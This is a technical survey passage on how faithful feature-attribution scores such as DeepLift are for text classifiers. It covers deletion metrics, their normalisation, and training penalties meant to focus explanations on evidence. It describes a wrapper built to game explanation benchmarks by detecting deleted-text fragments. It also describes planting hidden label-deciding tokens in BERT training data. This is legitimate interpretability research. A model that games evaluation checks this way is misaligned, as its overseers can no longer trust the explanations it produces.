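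The sign of sufficiency varies between papers, so anyone comparing them needs to check it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, reverse the subtraction so that higher scores are better. Higher is also better in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which counts how often the label stays the same when only the top-scored text is kept. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes sufficiency as the effect of removing the top tokens, which is usually called comprehensiveness, but its formula compares the whole text with those tokens alone, as DeYoung and colleagues do.

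*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies these scores to large language models, with cut-offs from 10 to 50% of the tokens. The objections to the scores, which researchers first raised for BERT-sized classifiers, therefore matter for much larger models too.

### Inputs the classifier never saw

Deletion produces texts unlike those in the training data. A ten-sentence report without its third sentence still looks like a report, but a sufficiency test may leave one sentence among nine stretches of mask tokens. If the probability then falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar form of the input.

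Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this version of the objection is too weak. They argue that, for a single trained classifier, replacing part of the text clearly caused the drop. Their own objection concerns what determines the size of the change. If a BERT model is fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of single words, masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never occurred in the fine-tuning data. The output on that token depends largely on factors such as the network's random starting values, and so does every score that uses it for comparison. People expect importance scores to reflect what a classifier learned from data, but these scores partly reflect accidents of training.

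Ordinary classifiers seem to handle masks badly. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) gave fully masked texts to normally fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers, which did worse than always picking the most common label.

Both groups respond by training on masked text. For every text in a batch, Hase and colleagues add a copy with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on whole texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while robustness to random deletions improved by as much as 22.9 points. Madsen and colleagues mask a random share of the tokens, from 0 to 100%, in half of each batch. They found no loss of accuracy on 16 datasets, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. They also tested statistically whether masked texts produced unusual values inside the network, and only the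 classifiers trained with masking passed consistently.

This is a good answer for someone about to train a classifier, but less help to someone who wants to explain an existing one, because masked training produces a different classifier, which may rely on different sentences. Masked training probably also encourages the classifier to find backup clues in the remaining text, because the masked copies keep their labels even when the evidence is gone.

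Masked training can change the scores a great deal. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against source texts, it lowered LIME's comprehensiveness from 34 to 22 points. Hase and colleagues see such drops as a sign that the ordinary scores were inflated, since unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a deletion that sends the classifier's confidence to 0 or 1. For Integrated Gradients, the method in their study most similar to DeepLift, sufficiency improved on all five datasets in the main comparison, but comprehensiveness worsened on four.

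Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn the idea of masked training into part of a definition. They call an attribution faithful only relative to a model, a set of permitted interventions and a tolerance. It must satisfy two conditions:

- *Agreement*: the scores predict the observed effect of each permitted intervention to within the tolerance.
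- *Validity*: training included the altered inputs that the interventions produce, or explicitly regularised the model for them.

The language model Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked tokens, so the mask comes to represent missing information. Models trained only to predict the next token don't learn such a representation. Under this definition, a deletion test on an ordinary classifier fails the validity condition regardless of the scores.

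Validity does not solve the problem of redundancy, as the agreement condition shows. Suppose the permitted interventions are to remove the displacement sentence, the mass-effect sentence or both, and that the predicted effect of removing both is the sum of their scores. Scores of 0.02 and 0.04 predict the single removals exactly, but predict a drop of 0.06 for the joint removal when the real drop is 0.88. The Shapley values of 0.43 and 0.45 predict the joint removal exactly but are far too high for the single ones. No pair of scores can match all three drops. Edin and colleagues describe the same conflict for any score that must match both separate and joint deletions in a model where either of two features is enough for the prediction. Studies of which sentences a classifier used should therefore report the effects of some joint deletions as well as one score per sentence.

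### High scores without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed that both deletion scores can be raised almost at will without changing the classifier's ordinary behaviour. They put an existing classifier and its attribution method inside a wrapper with a second BERT model, which is trained to distinguish whole texts from the two kinds of fragment that the tests create.

If the detector recognises a whole text, the wrapper passes it to the original classifier, so the prediction and explanation stay the same. If it recognises the top-scored words on their own, the wrapper assigns probability 1 to the label they came from. If it recognises a text without those words, the wrapper assigns that label probability 0. The detector has to learn the last two cases separately for each label, but it mostly succeeds because the fragments look so unlike normal text.

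On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's task score. It raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen highlights from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the wrapper. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average, because the original classifier was already about 86% confident when given only the highlighted words. On some other datasets, the detector's mistakes slightly changed the predictions on whole texts.

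One reply is that the scores were right about the wrapped classifier, which does respond to those deletions as measured, and that the mistake is to draw conclusions about whole texts from fragments. The wrapper has to be built on purpose, so its existence does not prove that a normally trained classifier has misleading scores. Masked training might also remove the contrast between fragments and whole texts that the detector uses. Hsia and colleagues object that making the fragments familiar removes one flaw but gives no positive reason to trust the scores.

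The result is more worrying for regularised classifiers, because their training can reward similar behaviour even when nobody intends to cheat. One of Tang and colleagues' terms rewards uncertain predictions when the marked sentences are missing. A classifier can satisfy this term as intended, by relying on those sentences, but it might also do so by detecting signs of deletion and giving uncertain predictions whenever they appear. Either strategy would raise the comprehensiveness of the marked sentences.

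A simple control is to delete the same amount of text elsewhere in the report. If the probability falls just as far, the classifier is probably reacting to the gap. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar similarly count a ranking as faithful only if masking its top tokens lowers accuracy more than masking random ones. They also recalculate the scores after each round of masking, so that a token can move up the ranking once another token carrying the same information has been masked. Deleting text elsewhere would detect a classifier that treats every gap alike, but not Hsia and colleagues' wrapper, which learns to recognise a specific kind of deletion.

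### Comparing two classifiers

Even with familiar inputs and an honest classifier, the same deletion score can mean different things for different classifiers. Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with two linear models that take four features, each either 0 or 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

With all four features present, both models output 1. Because they are linear, the true contribution of each feature is simply its weight, so there is no doubt about the correct attribution. Deleting the features from the largest weight to the smallest gives the following drops:

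| Model | After 1 deletion | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f₁ | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| f₂ | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Comprehensiveness is higher for f₂, and sufficiency is better (0.35 against 0.50), only because f₂ relies mostly on one feature. Although both attributions are perfectly accurate, someone who took these scores as measures of faithfulness would conclude that f₂ has the better explanation.

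This is a problem for research on regularisation, because regularisation is meant to turn classifiers like f₁ into classifiers like f₂. If it does, the deletion scores will tend to improve even when the accuracy of the attributions hasn't changed. Relying on fewer inputs may be good, but Edin and colleagues recommend measuring it separately.

The way features combine matters as well. Edin and colleagues also consider a model in which either member of a pair is enough, and another in which both members are needed:

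f₃ = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

They tried every possible deletion order. The best comprehensiveness any ranking achieves is 0.6 for f₃ and 0.925 for f₄, and the best sufficiency is 0.325 for f₃ and 0.65 for f₄. The redundant model therefore does worse on one score and better on the other.

Their solution is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and that text:

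normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

The limits are 0.50 and 0.75 for f₁, and 0.35 and 0.90 for f₂. In both models, the true attributions now get the best possible scores, a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

Finding the limits exactly means considering every deletion order, which is impractical for long lists of tokens. Edin and colleagues therefore use beam search, which extends only the most promising orders at each step. This took about ten minutes per text for BERT at its maximum length of 512 tokens. Deleting whole sentences instead of tokens makes the problem much easier. A ten-sentence report has 3.6 million deletion orders but only 1,024 subsets of sentences, so a program can run the classifier on every subset and calculate the exact limits from the results.

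The normalised scores were tested on 12 publicly available models, with eight attribution methods including DeepLift. Normalisation changed the order of attribution methods within a model little, with rank correlations between raw and normalised comprehensiveness of 0.81 to 0.99 on the five datasets of longer texts. It changed the order of models more. For comprehensiveness, the correlation between the raw and normalised orders of models was 0.93 on one set of film reviews but 0.25 on news articles, and for sufficiency it was as low as 0.43. Some differences between models remained after normalisation. On restaurant and business reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model.

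Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared unnormalised scores across models, and several of these compared regularised classifiers with ordinary ones. One of the eleven is by Hase and colleagues, so part of the drop they saw after masked training may come from a change in the limits and not from worse explanations. Edin and colleagues say that normalisation is needed even when comparing two copies of a network that differ only in their random starting values.

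Normalisation makes the scores more comparable, but the other problems of deletion tests remain. In the four-sentence report, the ranking that puts the displacement sentence first and the mass-effect sentence last has a normalised comprehensiveness of only 0.02. Rescaling corrects for the highest possible score, but it doesn't raise the score of a ranking for finding one of two sufficient sentences.

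### Planted evidence

The deletion tests are indirect because nobody knows in advance what the classifier used. Another approach is to arrange the training data so that the experimenter knows this. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* sets out a procedure for doing so with text classifiers. The researchers copied texts from a real dataset, inserted artificial tokens that never occur in normal text, and let those tokens determine the label. They added enough of these texts to make the dataset 20% larger, then trained one classifier on the mixture and another on the original data.

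They used three kinds of planted rule. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In another, that token determines the label only if a second special token also appears in the text. In the third, two tokens appear together and their order determines the label.

On new texts that all contain planted tokens, the BERT classifiers trained on the mixture averaged 99.9% accuracy, as expected if they had learned the rule. The classifier trained on the original data scored 50%, which is the chance level expected without the rule. Nothing else in those texts predicts the label, so the successful classifiers must have used the planted tokens, and a good attribution method should rank those tokens at the top.

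The BERT results for one dataset of film-review sentences illustrate how much the methods differ. Each number is the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top token for the single-token rule and the top two for the others.

| Method | Single token | Token plus context | Ordered pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the gradient vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
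| Integrated Gradients, mask reference | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The ranking of methods did not carry over to another architecture. With an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in sequence, input-times-gradient found the single token every time, while the length of the gradient did poorly on most of the datasets. A method could also do well on an easy rule and much worse on a harder one. On longer film reviews, input-times-gradient with the LSTM scored 1.00 when the rule depended on a single token, but 0.35 when it also depended on the token's context. Each classifier was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

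The planted-token test did not include DeepLift. Its poor result for input-times-gradient is still relevant, because DeepLift behaves more like that method in software that keeps plain gradients through much of a Transformer. Signed input-times-gradient also did poorly in Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's masking test. On the same film-review sentences, masking the tokens it ranked highest reduced performance less than masking random tokens. With absolute scores, the method did better than random, so the treatment of signs can change the result. The two tests agree less about the other methods. Signed Integrated Gradients clearly beat the length of the gradient under masking, whereas the length of the gradient did better with planted tokens.

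If a planted test shows that an attribution method misses a rule the classifier certainly uses, that is strong evidence against using the method to look for similar rules in the same type of classifier. Passing the test is weaker evidence in the method's favour, because artificial tokens that determine the label by themselves are easier to isolate than a radiologist's description of a displaced brain stem. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also object that a result for a classifier trained on altered data may not hold for the classifier of interest.

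*Explanation Bias is a Product* uses the opposite design, in which no word or position in the training data is associated with a label. If a method still consistently favours certain words or positions, the bias probably comes from the method itself. This test for false signals complements planted evidence, which reveals the real signals a method misses.

To test the effect of regularisation, an experimenter could plant a rule in unmarked sentences and train one classifier with the extra loss terms and one without. It would make sense to compare how well DeepLift finds the rule only after the accuracy checks had shown whether each classifier still uses it. Redundant evidence would be harder to study this way. If the experimenter plants the same clue in two sentences, accuracy on texts with only one copy can show that each copy is sufficient, but not how much the classifier relies on each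 when both are present.

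## Training terms that favour sparse or sufficient evidence

Researchers have tried many penalties in the loss function total loss = label loss + β × penalty. Some require evidence to be marked in at least part of the training data, while others need only the labels. The penalties act on different quantities, such as attention weights, gradients, or the output on a shortened text. Hardly any act on DeepLift scores, so whether DeepLift responds depends on how the penalised quantity affects its multipliers and differences from reference.

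### Attention on the marked evidence

Attention supervision acts on the weights with which the CLS token gathers information in the final layer. Let αᵢ be the weight on token i, and let E be the set of tokens in the marked evidence. Tang and colleagues add the term

attention loss = −log (sum of αᵢ over all tokens i in E)

The loss is 1.61 when 20% of the attention falls on the marked evidence and 0.22 when 80% does. Raising that share from 20% to 30% lowers the loss by 0.41, while raising it from 80% to 90% lowers the loss by only 0.12, so the term has the most effect on reports where most of the attention falls outside the evidence. The loss depends only on the total attention on the evidence, so the classifier can satisfy the term by attending to a single token of the marked sentence, even its full stop.

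DeepLift scores may follow the attention weights because attention computes a weighted sum. Suppose the classifier's raw score is α₁v₁ + α₂v₂, where α₁ and α₂ are the attention weights on two sentences, and v₁ and v₂ come from the sentences' final-layer vectors and are both 1 on the report and 0 on the reference. If the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and DeepLift treats them as fixed, the sentences get DeepLift scores of 0.2 and 0.8. If training reverses the weights, the DeepLift scores reverse too.

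That determines the credit only at the final layer. By then, the vector for "midline" contains information from other tokens, which in the invented hospital may include the template phrase. A classifier could copy the template's signal into the marked tokens in an early layer and attend to those tokens at the end. Its attention loss would be close to zero even if it ignored the midline shift. The CLS token could also pick up the template phrase early and keep it, because each Transformer layer adds to a vector instead of replacing it. In both cases an accurate attribution would trace the credit back to the template phrase, so attention supervision doesn't guarantee that DeepLift scores concentrate on the marked sentence. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that attention is "not entirely connected with what the model uses".

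### Uncertainty without the marked evidence

The other term that Tang and colleagues use, entropy maximisation, works by changing the text. The program deletes the marked evidence from a report and trains the classifier to be undecided about the rest, by rewarding high entropy:

entropy = −Σ P(label) × log P(label)

For two labels, entropy is 0.33 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when both are 0.5. The shortened reports are extra training examples, and the classifier still has to label the complete reports correctly.

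If a classifier simply adds up evidence, its raw score is e + u, where e comes from the marked sentences, u comes from the unmarked ones, and both are zero on the reference. The classifier is undecided without the marked evidence only when u is zero, and DeepLift then gives the whole difference from the reference score to the marked sentences. But the training term constrains only the total of u, so two unmarked sentences can contribute +2 and −2 and still leave the classifier undecided. A ranking by absolute scores would still put both near the top.

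A classifier can also satisfy the entropy-maximisation term while relying partly on an unmarked sentence. If it confidently predicts "positive" only when a report contains both the marked midline shift and the unmarked template phrase, deleting the midline shift makes the prediction uncertain, as the term requires. The term makes the marked evidence necessary for a confident prediction, but that evidence may not be sufficient.

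Incomplete markings cause a different problem. If the keyword rule in the MRI work marks the sentence that names mass effect but misses the one describing the displaced brain stem, the shortened report still contains good evidence. The term then trains the classifier to ignore that evidence, while the label loss on other reports may train it to use similar sentences.

### Penalties on the attributions themselves

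Attention supervision treats attention as an attribution and uses the loss to change it during training. Attributions used this way are called guided attributions. For text, *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) also guides input-times-gradient and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) describe the general method in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, which is to compute the attributions during training and add any differentiable function of them to the loss.

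An early example comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their annotators mark the inputs that should *not* matter. With A_d = 1 for such an input and 0 for the others, the penalty on one document is

gradient penalty = Σ over inputs d of (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ over labels k of log p_k)²

The penalty shrinks the gradients of irrelevant inputs because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients of relevant inputs should be. They may even be small when the classifier is confident. Documents without annotations have A = 0 everywhere, so they add nothing to the penalty.

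The logarithm keeps the penalty from nearly vanishing on confident predictions. With two labels, and p as the probability of "positive", the derivative inside the brackets equals (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the difference between the labels' raw scores. At p = 0.9, the square of that gradient is therefore multiplied by 0.64. Penalising the gradient of the probability instead would multiply it by only 0.0081. Ross and colleagues report that log probabilities worked best in practice.

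Where software computes DeepLift with plain gradients, shrinking a gradient also shrinks the score. Where the network is saturated, a small gradient need not mean a small score. In the two-phrase network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), suppose the second phrase is the hospital's template. When a report contains both phrases, both gradients are zero, so the penalty is zero too, but the Rescale rule still gives the template a score of 0.5. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, make this objection to gradient penalties in general.

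Integrated Gradients avoids saturation. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, penalise the squared distance between each token's Integrated Gradients score aᵢ and a target tᵢ:

prior loss = Σ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

They trained a classifier to detect toxic comments and set the target score for identity terms to 0, so that it wouldn't treat words such as "gay" as toxic. In another experiment they set the target for known toxic words to 1. For all other words the target equals the current score, so those words add nothing to the loss. A target of 1 can be impossible to meet, because the scores must add up to a difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Two toxic words in the same comment can't both score 1 unless other words have negative scores.

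A penalty on Integrated Gradients may also change DeepLift scores. According to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), DeepLift's Rescale rule is a layer-by-layer version of Integrated Gradients, and the two give similar results when a network has few layers. RoBERTa's base model has twelve Transformer layers, each with several steps, so the resemblance may be weak there.

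Sparsity penalties need no markings, because they reward concentration on any input. Erion and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality better known from income statistics. Let gᵢ be the average absolute attribution of feature i over the dataset, and let n be the number of features. The penalty is −2G, where

G = Σ over all pairs i, j of |gᵢ − gⱼ| / (2n × Σ gᵢ)

For four features, G is 0 when their attributions are equal, 0.45 when their shares are 70, 10, 10 and 10%, and 0.75 when one feature has the entire attribution. The averaging suits medical records, where each feature is the same measurement for every patient, but not reports, where the seventh sentence of one has no particular relation to the seventh sentence of another.

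*SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (2025) works on one prediction at a time, which fits text better. Its penalty is the entropy of the attribution shares, which is 1.39 for four equal shares, 0.94 for the 70–10–10–10 split and zero when one feature has the entire share. Training aims to lower this entropy, whereas Tang and colleagues' term raises the entropy of the label probabilities. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) instead penalises the sum of absolute Shapley values. According to the paper, this changes the learned model but not the explanation method.

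### Two inputs and a sparsity penalty

A linear classifier with two inputs shows when a sparsity penalty helps. Its raw score for "positive" is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Each input is 1 if the report contains a certain phrase and −1 if it doesn't, and its reference value is 0. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, describes an input's DeepLift score as the effect of setting that input to its reference value. This description is exact for a linear classifier, where the score is the weight times the input's difference from its reference. Since the reference is 0, the score here is wᵢxᵢ.

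Let half of the reports be positive. The first phrase agrees with the label in 90% of reports and the second in 60%, with independent errors. The label loss is lowest when w₁ = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and w₂ = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Adding 0.05 times the sum of the absolute DeepLift scores moves the optimum:

| Classifier | w₁ | w₂ | Label loss | Penalty × 0.05 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
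| Best without the penalty | 2.20 | 0.41 | 0.318 | 0.130 | 0.448 |
| Best with the penalty | 1.73 | 0 | 0.336 | 0.087 | 0.423 |

The first phrase, which is the more informative input, rises from 84% to 100% of the attribution. This reflects a real change in the classifier, because the new one doesn't respond to the second phrase. The predicted labels stay the same because the first phrase already outweighed the second.

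The outcome is different when the inputs are equally informative. If the two phrases always appear together in the training reports, only the sum of the weights affects the label loss. Take three classifiers whose weights add up to 2, and a report with both phrases:

| Weights, which equal the DeepLift scores | Sum of absolute scores | Sum of squared scores | Entropy of the shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
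| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The sum of absolute scores is the same whether the weight is all on one input, all on the other, or split evenly. Penalising squared scores favours an even split. The entropy and Gini penalties favour putting all the weight on one input, but they are equally low for either, so the classifier's starting values decide which input gets it.

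Suppose the first phrase is the hospital's template and the second is the midline shift. On a later report with the midline shift but no template, the three classifiers give raw scores of 0, −2 and 2. Only the last is right, and nothing in the training labels or the sparsity penalty favours it. Marked evidence can favour it, since applying the penalty of Ross and colleagues to the template phrase leads to weights of 0 on the template and 2 on the midline shift. DeepLift describes all three classifiers correctly, so its scores can be accurate and highly concentrated even when a classifier relies on the wrong evidence.

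In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply attribution penalties to much larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Their penalties apply to directions in a model's internal vectors that represent a concept, such as an applicant's gender, rather than to individual words. They prove that if the output is a linear function of those vectors, and the vectors vary along the penalised direction, then penalties on gradients, input-times-gradient, Integrated Gradients and several other attributions all reach zero exactly when the weight on the concept is zero, so the choice of attribution makes little difference.

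The choice matters when training can change the layers that produce the vectors. Input-times-gradient and Integrated Gradients include the input as a factor, so a network can satisfy the penalty either by no longer using the concept or by no longer encoding it. A DeepLift score is also a product, in this case of a multiplier and a difference from reference. If a network learned to give the template phrase the same vectors as a reference made of mask tokens, the phrase's score would be zero whatever the multiplier.

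### The same output from less text

Another approach trains the classifier to give the same output when most of the text is missing. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, do this with token masking, for a classifier that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. They start with two copies of a trained classifier: a teacher, which stays fixed, and a student, which they train further. For each batch, the program first searches for a sparse mask M, with values between 0 and 1, by minimising

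size of M + β × |student(full text) − student(masked text)|

The size is the sum of the mask's values. A value of 1 keeps the original input and a value of 0 replaces it with the corresponding part of a text made of mask tokens. After the search, the program rounds the mask to zeros and ones, which hides about 90% of the input. It then trains the student to minimise

|student(full text) − teacher(full text)| + λ × |student(full text) − student(masked text)|

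The four-sentence report from the discussion of sufficiency shows what the search would keep if it worked on whole sentences. The probability of "positive" is 0.96 for the full report, 0.94 for the mass-effect sentence alone, and 0.96 for that sentence together with the displacement sentence. With β = 20, the loss is 1 + 20 × 0.02 = 1.4 for the mass-effect sentence alone and 2 for both, so the search drops the displacement sentence. With β = 100, the losses are 3 and 2, so it keeps both. Whether the search keeps redundant evidence therefore depends on β, which the experimenter chooses.

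Text made up entirely of mask tokens is also a common DeepLift reference. If the student gives the same output on the masked text as on the full text, the kept parts alone produce the entire difference from that reference. In a classifier that adds up evidence, the contributions of the hidden parts must then be zero or cancel out. But if either of two sentences is enough on its own, DeepLift can still divide the credit between them when both are present. A sparse mask also doesn't necessarily select just a few sentences. It has a separate value for every number in every token's vector, so hiding 90% of the numbers could leave a little of each sentence visible.

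Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, use gradients to choose which words to hide. At each training step, their method replaces each of the words with the lowest gradients with the previous high-gradient word, which keeps the text the same length. It then adds λ × KL(output on full text ‖ output on altered text) to the label loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the output on the full text is (0.9, 0.1), KL is 0 when the output on the altered text is the same and 0.23 when it is (0.6, 0.4).

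The training is meant to lower the gradients of irrelevant words, which would also lower their DeepLift scores in software that relies on plain gradients. But the training uses the classifier's own gradients to choose which words count as irrelevant. If the classifier already relies on the template phrase, that phrase probably has a high gradient and stays in the text, while a description of the midline shift is removed if its gradient is low. The training may then strengthen the classifier's reliance on the template phrase.

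Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, turn the two deletion scores into losses. Let r be the top-scored text and L the cross-entropy for the correct label. With a margin m, the losses are

comprehensiveness loss = max(−m, L(full text) − L(text without r)) + m

sufficiency loss = max(−m, L(r alone) − L(full text)) + m

The margin limits how much the classifier can reduce the comprehensiveness loss by making worse predictions on the shortened text. Without it, the loss could keep falling indefinitely.

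In the four-sentence report, let r be the mass-effect sentence. Without r, the probability of "positive" is still 0.92, so L rises only from 0.04 to 0.08. With a margin of 1, the comprehensiveness loss is 0.96. It reaches zero only if the classifier does much worse without r, which means the displacement sentence can no longer be sufficient evidence. The comprehensiveness loss therefore penalises the use of redundant evidence. Training with it may concentrate DeepLift scores, but the classifier could then miss a report that describes the displacement without naming mass effect.

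These losses mostly change the classifier to fit the explanation. Selecting the top k% of tokens by score isn't differentiable, so the losses can't adjust the scores directly. They adjust how the classifier responds to the selected text. If the scores come from a separate network that shares layers with the classifier, those layers receive both kinds of training. Chan and colleagues can also train the scoring network on marked evidence, but the two deletion losses don't require it.

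*IvRA* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2024) applies the same kind of losses to an explanation built from attention. It uses trainable weights to combine the features, attention heads and layers into one score per token, so training can change the explanation as well as the classifier.

### Smoothness terms

Smoothness terms train a classifier to change its output little when its input changes slightly. They need only the labels. The simplest is input-gradient regularisation, which Edin and colleagues adapted to medical coding by adding

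λ × ‖∇L‖

to the loss. Here ∇L contains the gradient of the label loss for every number in every token's vector, and the double bars stand for its length, the square root of the sum of squares. This is close to the penalty of Ross and colleagues with every input marked as irrelevant.

Edin and colleagues intended the penalty to reduce the number of features the model relies on, but the linear example suggests that it can do the opposite when evidence is redundant. For a two-label linear classifier, the length of the gradient is (1 − p) times the length of the weight vector, where p is the probability of the correct label. Weights of 1 and 1 have a length of 1.41, compared with 2 for weights of 2 and 0, so the penalty favours the even split when p is the same. The penalty also shrinks as p rises, whichever inputs raise it.

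Adversarial training changes the input instead of penalising a gradient. The version that Edin and colleagues use searches for the noise that most increases the label loss, changing each number in the token vectors by at most ε, and adds the loss on the noisy text to the loss on the original. In the linear example, the worst noise lowers the raw score of the correct label by ε × (|w₁| + |w₂|). Adversarial training therefore acts much like a penalty on the sum of absolute DeepLift scores. It discourages weight on weakly informative inputs, but it doesn't favour either of two redundant ones.

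*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) explicitly connects smoothness with attribution. Its training method searches for a slightly altered input, computes the Integrated Gradients of the label loss from the original input to the altered one, and penalises the total size of these attributions. The penalty falls if small changes to the input receive little attribution.

Li, He and colleagues (2023) combine several of these ideas in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement*. They penalise input gradients and use virtual adversarial training, which chooses noise to maximise the change in the output instead of the label loss. They also train the classifier's attention to be closer to its own Integrated Gradients scores, both on the full text and after masking the lowest-scored words. These scores replace marked evidence as the target, so the target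 is wrong if the classifier starts out relying on a shortcut, as in saliency-guided training. The combination takes 2.1 times as long as ordinary training.

### Why DeepLift usually stays outside the loss

Most of these studies use DeepLift only after training. Tang and colleagues use it to extract evidence sentences, and the studies by Edin, Ismail, Li and their colleagues include it among several methods for inspecting the trained network. Chan and colleagues use it as a baseline. Keeping DeepLift out of training has the advantage that if its scores change after training on attention or masked text, the loss did not directly reward that change.

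Studies that penalise DeepLift scores themselves are hard to find, if any exist. The closest method may be contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), from Rieger and colleagues (2019). It penalises scores from contextual decomposition, which, like DeepLift, passes quantities through the network using special rules for each kind of layer. Hesse and colleagues describe a practical drawback of such methods, which is that each component of the network needs its own custom module, and that module may lack support for graphics processors.

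DeepLift has been hard to implement for BERT even without a penalty. *Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019), a study of question answering, used a hand-written version of DeepLift's backward pass because PyTorch's mechanism for modifying that pass did not support BERT's complex modules. It also changed the algorithm to save memory. Captum now handles more of these operations, but training on the scores also requires calculating how they change with the network's parameters, which means differentiating through the backward pass that produced them. A Rescale multiplier depends on the parameters through both the report and the reference.

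Computing time would probably be a smaller obstacle. Hesse and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input. Liu and Avci's training took 30 minutes instead of one when they used 50 points on each line from reference to input, and six minutes with 10 points. Chan and colleagues found that 50 points required too much computation and used three. Erion and colleagues' expected gradients method draws a random reference and a random point on the line at each training step, and can work with one extra gradient calculation each time. DeepLift needs only one backward pass, so the computing time for a DeepLift penalty should be closer to that of a gradient penalty than to that of an Integrated Gradients penalty.

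Hesse and colleagues show that if a network uses only weighted sums without constant terms and functions such as ReLU, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference equals input-times-gradient. An early DeepLift paper, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), implies that DeepLift scores are also similar to input-times-gradient under these conditions. A penalty on input-times-gradient would then act on all three methods. Transformers don't meet these conditions, because the outputs of softmax and layer normalisation don't scale in proportion to their inputs, and a reference made of mask tokens isn't zero.

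A DeepLift penalty would also have a flaw that faster software can't remove. These two networks give the same output for every possible pair of inputs:

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

For an input of (3, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), both networks output 1. The Rescale rule scores the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second, while Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. If x₂ were an unmarked sentence, training could halve its absolute DeepLift score by turning the second network into the first, without changing the prediction on any text, whole or shortened.

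## The experiments on brain MRI reports and Wikipedia passages

Tang and colleagues published their study in October 2021 and revised it in May 2022. They used DeepLift only after training. Their experiments covered a small set of hospital reports, with hardly any evidence marked for training, and a much larger dataset of tens of thousands of instances from Wikipedia.

The hospital set has 327 brain MRI reports for training and another 86 for testing. A RoBERTa classifier predicts whether a report describes a finding such as mass effect or contrast enhancement (tissue looking brighter after the injection of a contrast agent). In 10% of the training reports, or about 33, a keyword rule marked the sentences that name the finding as evidence. Radiology residents marked the evidence in the test reports.

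The Wikipedia set is adapted from DocRED, in which annotators recorded the relations between the people, places and organisations in a passage, along with the sentences that support each relation. *Document-Level Relation Extraction with Sentences Importance Estimation and Focusing* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example passage that introduces the band Rage Against the Machine in its first sentence and lists the drummer Brad Wilk among "the group" in its second. A reader needs both sentences to conclude that Wilk is a member of the band. The adapted version has 38,180 training instances. The classifier receives a passage and the names of two entities, and has to predict the relation between them.

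### From a ranking to a set of sentences

A ranking doesn't settle how many sentences count as evidence. Tang and colleagues let the classifier decide, with a procedure that works as follows:

1. The classifier reads the whole document, and the program records the predicted label and its probability.
2. DeepLift scores the tokens for that label, and the program ranks the sentences by the average absolute score of their tokens.
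3. The classifier reads the top-ranked sentence alone.
4. If it predicts the same label with at least 0.8 of the original probability, the program stops and returns that sentence as the evidence. If not, the program adds the next sentence in the ranking and tries again.

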